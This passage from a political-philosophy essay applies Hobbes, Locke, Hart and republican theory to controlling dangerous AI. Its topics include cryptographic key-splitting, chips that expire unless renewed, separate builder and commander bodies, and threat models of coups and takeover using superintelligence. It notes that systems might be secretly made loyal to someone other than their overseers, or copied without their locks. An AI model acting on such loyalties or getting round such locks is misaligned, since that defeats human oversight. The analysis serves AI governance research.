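The invented comparison uses each choice's average result, which requires probabilities that nobody has. An alternative that needs no probabilities is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule cannot decide between a sovereign and anarchy, because either could lead to permanent tyranny or extinction. A sovereign may fail to prevent extinction, and anarchy may end in the victory of its most ruthless member. If a sovereign risked only tyranny and anarchy risked only extinction, the rule would favour Locke if tyranny were worse and Hobbes if it were not.

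In *Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice* (1980), Gregory Kavka, who later rebuilt Hobbes's argument for government, proposed a different rule for choosing between potential disasters that nobody can measure precisely. People should choose the option most likely to avoid disaster altogether. In the example, that chance is about 61 per cent under anarchy, compared with 80 per cent under a sovereign who ends the yearly risk, 62 per cent under one who halves it and 55 per cent under one who cuts it by a quarter. Kavka's rule requires only a judgement about which chance is greater, but the chances under anarchy and under the sovereign who halves the risk are so close that a small error would reverse the choice.

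Others would prefer the option people can undo later. A reader of *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway* objected to giving a superintelligence a fixed set of values because nobody could correct the choice if it proved wrong. The same reasoning favours delaying the creation of a sovereign, because people under anarchy can still create one, while his subjects may be unable to remove him. In the example, waiting ten years carries about a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the delay let people learn enough to cut the chance of a predatory ruler from 20 to 10 per cent, it would be worth that risk, provided tyranny and catastrophe were equally bad.

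Waiting assumes that people will still be able to act when the danger becomes clear. Bostrom doubts this, because a system that could watch everybody would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might spread in hours or days. He considers building the system in advance and leaving most of its powers unused. People could then wait without being defenceless, but a tyrant would only have to switch the system on. Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. It would do so only if its builders could make their system harder for one person to switch on than the one a frightened government would build.

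## Whether power over dangerous AI can be single and still limited

Locke accepted government but objected to absolute rulers. If people can limit a single authority over dangerous AI, they can have most of the protection Hobbes promised without submitting to an absolute ruler. Otherwise they must choose between anarchy and absolute rule, and if Locke is right, both are bad. Hobbes thought people couldn't limit a sovereign. According to his regress argument, whoever can limit a sovereign is the real sovereign, so somebody always holds unlimited power.

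### Limits without a final enforcer

The usual answer to Hobbes is that many separate people can enforce a limit by following the same rule, with nobody above them. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart developed this answer in *The Concept of Law* (1961). British judges, ministers and police all treat what Parliament enacts as law. Hart calls such a shared practice a rule of recognition. Nobody enacted it, and it exists only because officials follow it and criticise colleagues who don't.

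The practice can include limits. If Congress set up a national church, American courts would not treat the act as law, because the Constitution withholds that power. Congress would have failed to make a law, much as a person without witnesses may fail to make a valid will, but it would not have disobeyed a superior. So the regress can end in a practice that many people share rather than in a person with unlimited power.

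Hobbes could ask why officials would keep to the practice when a ruler threatens them. The political theorist Russell Hardin, in *Liberalism, Constitutionalism, and Democracy* (1999), compares a constitution to the convention of driving on one side of the road. Drivers keep to their side because everyone else does, whereas a contract needs someone to enforce it. Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) describes a ruler who can rob one group as long as another doesn't resist. A constitution helps by specifying in advance which acts both groups should treat as an attack on both. In Weingast's example, England in the 1680s, the Tories backed the Crown while it persecuted the Whigs, until James II turned on the Tories too. Leaders of both parties helped remove him in 1688, and Parliament put limits on the Crown in writing the next year.

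Suppose a ruler takes 3 units from one of two groups, each group loses 1 unit if it resists, and he falls only if both resist. The group he spared loses 1 by helping the other. But if it stands by and he then robs one group at random every year, it will lose an average of 1.5 a year, so it should help. If the ruler has machines that can defeat both groups together, the spared group still loses 1 by helping but achieves nothing. Neither group will then resist, however clearly the constitution defines an abuse.

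Hart's officials also need real power, because a president's forces may not let stand a decision that the officials were entitled to make. In February 2018 the Supreme Court of the Maldives ordered the release of jailed opposition politicians. President Abdulla Yameen's security forces arrested two of the five judges, and the other three withdrew the order. In South Korea, soldiers did let such a decision stand. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, but 190 members got in and voted to end it. The soldiers did not drag them out, and Yoon lifted martial law about six hours after declaring it.

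*Liberty by Design* counts soldiers' refusals among the unwritten safeguards that people rely on. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part II* calls liberal democracy the by-product of a technological balance that AI will almost certainly change. That balance has not disappeared yet. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, in the October 2026 issue of the Journal of Democracy, points out that autocrats still depend on human enforcers.

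### Mutual restraint

Hobbes offered a choice between anarchy, in which nobody commands, and hierarchy, in which somebody does. In *The Philadelphian system* (1995), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that there is a third arrangement, "negarchy", in which the parties can stop each other but none can command the rest. His example is the American Union from 1787 to 1861. The states kept their own militias, so the federal government had no monopoly of legitimate force, but the states were not independent. Deudney thinks Hobbes was wrong to say that "there cannot be a mixed state". He also cites Locke's remark about the man who commands 100,000, because his own theory of security counts despotism at home as a threat alongside foreign attack.

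The example also gives Hobbes some support. Militias that can restrain a government can also leave it helpless, as the Massachusetts militia did in the 1780s when it refused to put down a rebellion of debtors. The Union lasted 74 years and then broke down in a war that killed more than 600,000 people. The power to restrain the government also protected only those who had a share in that power. By 1860 almost 4 million people in the United States were enslaved, and the slave states used their power to block federal action against slavery.

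Deudney goes on to argue in *Bounding Power* that technology has enlarged the area within which people need such restraints, so that political liberty now requires global unions. In a 2008 review, Takashi Inoguchi objects that Deudney does not make clear how people could form these unions without a great deal of violence or a rigid hierarchy, both of which Deudney wants to avoid. Inoguchi asks, for example, who would persuade the nuclear powers to give up their weapons.

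States may already restrain each other without a union. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which any state that seeks sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres. They think the AI powers are roughly in this position now. Such threats might prevent a single ruler from emerging, at some risk of war, but they would not limit one who had already achieved dominance.

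Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied republican ideas to superintelligence in *Bounding Power ~ ∞*, an essay published in January 2024 by *Isonomia Quarterly*, a magazine sympathetic to world government. In *Why Isonomia Quarterly?*, the magazine's editor, Christensen (2024), presents the essay as showing how constitutional republicanism can help with the problem of superintelligence. But *The Manhattan Trap* cites it for the claim that superintelligence may be incompatible with democratic institutions because it is too great a source of power for them to limit.

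Both readings make sense. Republics restrain power by setting comparable forces against each other, and no system of vetoes among human institutions can restrain something stronger than all of them together. So mutual restraint would have to begin earlier: people would have to divide control of the AI before any of them could use all of it.

### Winning the race and losing the republic

The case for racing to superintelligence assumes that the first state to build it would gain a decisive advantage over every foreign army. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that whoever controlled it, perhaps a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage at home. A coup would be far more likely to succeed, and democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people. A race would also force them to build the system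 quickly and in secret, leaving little time to make it put constitutional principles above its operators' orders. If nobody could limit its power, the best people could hope for would be "enlightened despotism".

The argument depends on AI improving quickly. If it improves gradually, other states will keep up, and a faction at home is also less likely to get a decisive lead. The argument also doesn't prove that every winner must lose its checks and balances, since a legislature could hold part of the controls from the start. But it does rebut the view that a democracy should win the race and can rely on its existing constitution to deal with the consequences.

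Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should prefer mutual restraint, because each would rather hold back if the other did. Suppose each of two states gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is at least a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will.

This treats a state as a single actor. Losing checks and balances is a disaster for citizens but benefits whoever ends up in command. If racing alone is worth 12 to that person, he does better by racing whether or not the rival races, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. A state may therefore need limits on its leader's power if it is to refrain from racing.

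### Limits on a single authority

*The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for AGI, describes their purpose as making people face consequences for abusing power. If AI replaced human force, many of the people who now impose those consequences could no longer do so.

#### Several keys

Two officers must turn keys together to launch an American land-based nuclear missile, but the president can order a launch on his own authority. A limited authority over AI would need a rule that restrains the person at the top, and the two-key rule restrains only subordinates.

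Cryptography makes it possible to limit a single power without soldiers. Since 1979 mathematicians have known how to split a password among five people so that any three can reconstruct it and any two learn nothing about it. Passwords split this way would suit rare and grave decisions. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) argues that nobody should be able to release irreversible power from "a single opaque point". It names three boundaries that people need to guard: irreversible decisions, critical resources and the system's own expansion.

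Keys protect best before the AI is first used. Once it is running, whoever controls the computers might copy it without the lock, or use its machines to seize the key holders. The key holders keep their power only if the system stops whenever they decline to renew their approval.

#### Separate bodies for building and command

After 1946, a civilian Atomic Energy Commission made and kept America's nuclear weapons. The armed forces wanted custody, arguing that they could not wait for a civilian agency in a surprise attack. President Truman refused in 1948, but by the early 1960s the military held most of the stockpile.

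*Locked Down* favours similar divisions for frontier AI, between the intelligence services and civilian agencies, the executive and the legislature, and the government and outside bodies. A builder with no right to give orders could still restrain a commander by withholding repairs and updates. That restraint would last only until the commander's AI could maintain and improve itself. The commander would also need his own inspectors, in case the builder had secretly made the system loyal to someone else.

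#### Outside evaluators

An independent evaluator can tell people when a ruler has exceeded its powers, but they need some other means of resisting it. METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face in detail, yet it had no authority to make OpenAI change anything.

Evaluators also offer a compromise between secrecy and openness. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) accepts that nobody should give an unverified stranger the means to help make a pathogen, but argues that people should know which trade-offs others are making for them. A few evaluators could inspect what the public can't safely see. They would need their own AI to understand what they saw, because a sovereign's AI would be an unreliable source of evidence against him. If AI replaced human enforcers, an evaluator could enforce a finding only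 if his signature were one of those required to use that AI.

#### Expiry dates

The English king's command of the army after 1689 is one of the closest historical examples of power that was both single and limited. He alone commanded the army, but he could not lawfully maintain it without Parliament. In 1689 Parliament let the Crown punish mutineers and deserters under military law for only a few months, and it renewed that power almost every year afterwards.

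Roman dictators could hold emergency command for at most six months, and for about three centuries they generally obeyed that limit. Then in 82 BC Sulla, who had taken Rome with an army loyal to him, became dictator with no fixed term. The time limit failed once soldiers looked to their general rather than the republic for rewards.

A ruler's robots need neither pay nor a law against mutiny, so they would keep working after his legal powers lapsed. The expiry date would have to be built into the hardware, for example with chips that shut down unless a separate body renews their permission to run. If each permission lasts 30 days, the ruler has up to 30 days to break the lock or make other chips, so the limit holds only if both would take him longer than that.

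#### Guaranteed exit

A world authority cannot have a complete monopoly over dangerous AI and also allow an exit that those who leave can enforce. It might promise never to touch a refuge for people who wanted to leave. The refuge could hold the authority to this promise if it had powerful AI of its own, but then the authority would no longer control all dangerous AI, and someone in the refuge might build the kind of weapon the monopoly was meant to prevent. Without such AI, the refuge would depend on the authority's good faith.

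As a compromise, the refuge might keep enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack and let the authority inspect its data centres. This would fail if superintelligence enabled the authority to undermine nuclear deterrence, an ability that *The Manhattan Trap* treats as a condition of a decisive military advantage. The refuge would then be as defenceless as before.

### How many people should share power?

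Five key holders are safer than one, but they could still agree to rule everyone else for their own benefit. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* examines how many people should hold power if the aim is a nearly ideal future. In its models, the best number is about 10,000 to 1,000,000, assuming the holders differ from each other as much as people picked at random from the world's population.

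One model has three types of power holder. "Bodhisattvas" are strongly committed to the correct values and want to use as much of the universe as possible for them. "Rivals" want the same resources for incompatible goals. "Easygoers" are content with a comfortable life in our galaxy and care little about the rest. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the future achieves *B*/(*R* + *B*) of its possible value. Adding power holders helps until the group is likely to include a bodhisattva, and after that, adding more makes little difference.

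Forethought also considers "destroyers", people who would ruin everything if one person had the power to do so. The figures below assume that 1 person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, that rivals are equally common, and that a single destroyer reduces the value to zero.

| Number of power holders | Average share of possible value with no destroyers | With one destroyer per million people |
|---|---|---|
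| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

Larger groups can also fund things that everyone values a little. If each person values a shared good at one thousandth of his favourite private project, a deal to fund it benefits them all only when at least 1,000 people join. People may also think better about their values among equals who disagree with them, though Forethought expects most of the gain from no longer being surrounded by yes-men to come from the first 10 to 100 holders of power.

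These results depend on guesses. Forethought puts the share of bodhisattvas between 1 in 4 and 1 in a million. It assumes that the correct morality values each additional galaxy as much as the last, and it leaves out fairness and the kind of people who seize power. It thinks accounting for such omissions would raise the best number of people to share power. It also thinks one person probably could not destroy everything, but Bostrom and Herd have given reasons to doubt this for nearer-term technologies. If they are right, fewer people should have direct access to dangerous AI, though many more could still vote on how to use it.

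The table's strongest result is for small numbers of power holders, where going from one to 100,000 raises the average from almost nothing to nearly half of what is possible. Ten conspirators from the same company would add less than the model implies, because they would probably think alike. Forethought therefore considers it particularly important to prevent coups by small groups, more so than a broader concentration of wealth. But the model measures the future's value by one moral standard, and it doesn't cover how 100,000 power holders would treat the billions of people without power.

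### Divided command in an emergency

A Hobbesian can reply that shared control will fail when people most need it. In 216 BC two Roman consuls who disagreed about tactics commanded the army on alternate days, and Hannibal destroyed it at Cannae. *The Philadelphian system* records that the American founders considered two executives on the Roman model, but that the memory of Cannae helped persuade them to appoint one commander-in-chief. Locke, too, thought it almost impracticable to put a commonwealth's force in separate hands.

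An attack by AI might leave even less time for argument. Lucas Assis, an independent researcher designing a constitutional framework for people and AI, accepts that a republic deliberates too slowly in some crises. He looks to the Roman dictatorship for a form of emergency power that does not depend on the holder's virtue. Sulla's career suggests that restraining a dictator depended more on his virtue, or at least on rivals with armies, than the Romans had hoped.

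However, shared control need not be less reliable than control by one man. Suppose five people hold keys, and each has a 10 per cent chance of supporting an abuse of power and a separate 10 per cent chance of failing to respond in a real emergency.

| Invented example | Chance that an abuse succeeds | Chance that nobody can act in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler with the only key | 10% | 10% |
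| Any one of five keys is enough | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five keys | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five keys | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three keys out of five is better than a single ruler on both counts, because a single ruler may also be ill, asleep or mistaken. This holds as long as each key holder is more likely than not to respond in time. The reply succeeds only for emergencies that are too fast for most of the holders, or in which the holders fail together, for instance because an attacker cuts their communications. For those cases, the holders could agree in advance on narrow defensive steps that the system may take at once, such as disconnecting a data centre, and require the keys for anything more. Someone who can falsely declare an emergency will then try to stretch what counts as defence.

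Acting quickly can also be dangerous. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 thought war might have begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of it. If the captain hadn't needed anyone's agreement, he might have started a war.

### A kind master

The case for limits has so far assumed that the ruler may be bad. The philosopher Philip Pettit, a leading modern republican, thinks people also need protection from a good one. On his account, one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity (Hamilton 2025, *Digital Domination*). A slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still unfree. The slave will probably watch his master's moods and avoid displeasing him, so the master controls him without doing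 anything. Pettit wants people to have "antipower", the means to hold those who govern them to account.

Not all interference is domination. In Pettit's example, an alcoholic may be grateful to the person who locks up the drink. An authority that stopped people from building dangerous AI would interfere with them, but it would not dominate them if they could hold it to that task. This agrees with Locke's point about the sergeant's limited command.

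Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, made a similar point in 2017 when they urged Elon Musk not to insist on a company structure that would let him "become a dictator" if he chose to (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). They objected to what the structure would allow, whatever Musk intended.

Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer define freedom as the absence of interference. They can say that a kind master reduces his slave's freedom only in proportion to the chance that he will interfere. On this view, the subjects of an AI-backed sovereign who was certain to stay kind would lose little freedom. How much the disagreement matters depends on how much weight people give to domination itself. In the earlier comparison, a 20 per cent chance of a predatory ruler who lasts 1,000 years means an average loss of 200 good years. If living under a kind ruler for just as long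 makes each year 2 per cent worse, the other 80 per cent adds only 16 years to that loss. A republican would object to measuring domination this way at all, because compensation would not answer a slave's objection to having a master, even a kind one.

Hamilton describes an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that an AI ruler might dominate people less than a human one, because algorithms have no will of their own and can apply rules without bad temper or pride. But they add that citizens must have equal influence over those in charge, or the algorithm may just carry out its makers' will. An AI-backed sovereign does not meet this condition, even if his machines treat people gently.

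Republicans also object to anarchy, because a strong neighbour can dominate a weak one without holding any office. They want a government that can restrain the neighbour but that citizens can keep in check. A kind ruler who agreed with them would have to give other people the power to stop him, and do so while they could still use it.
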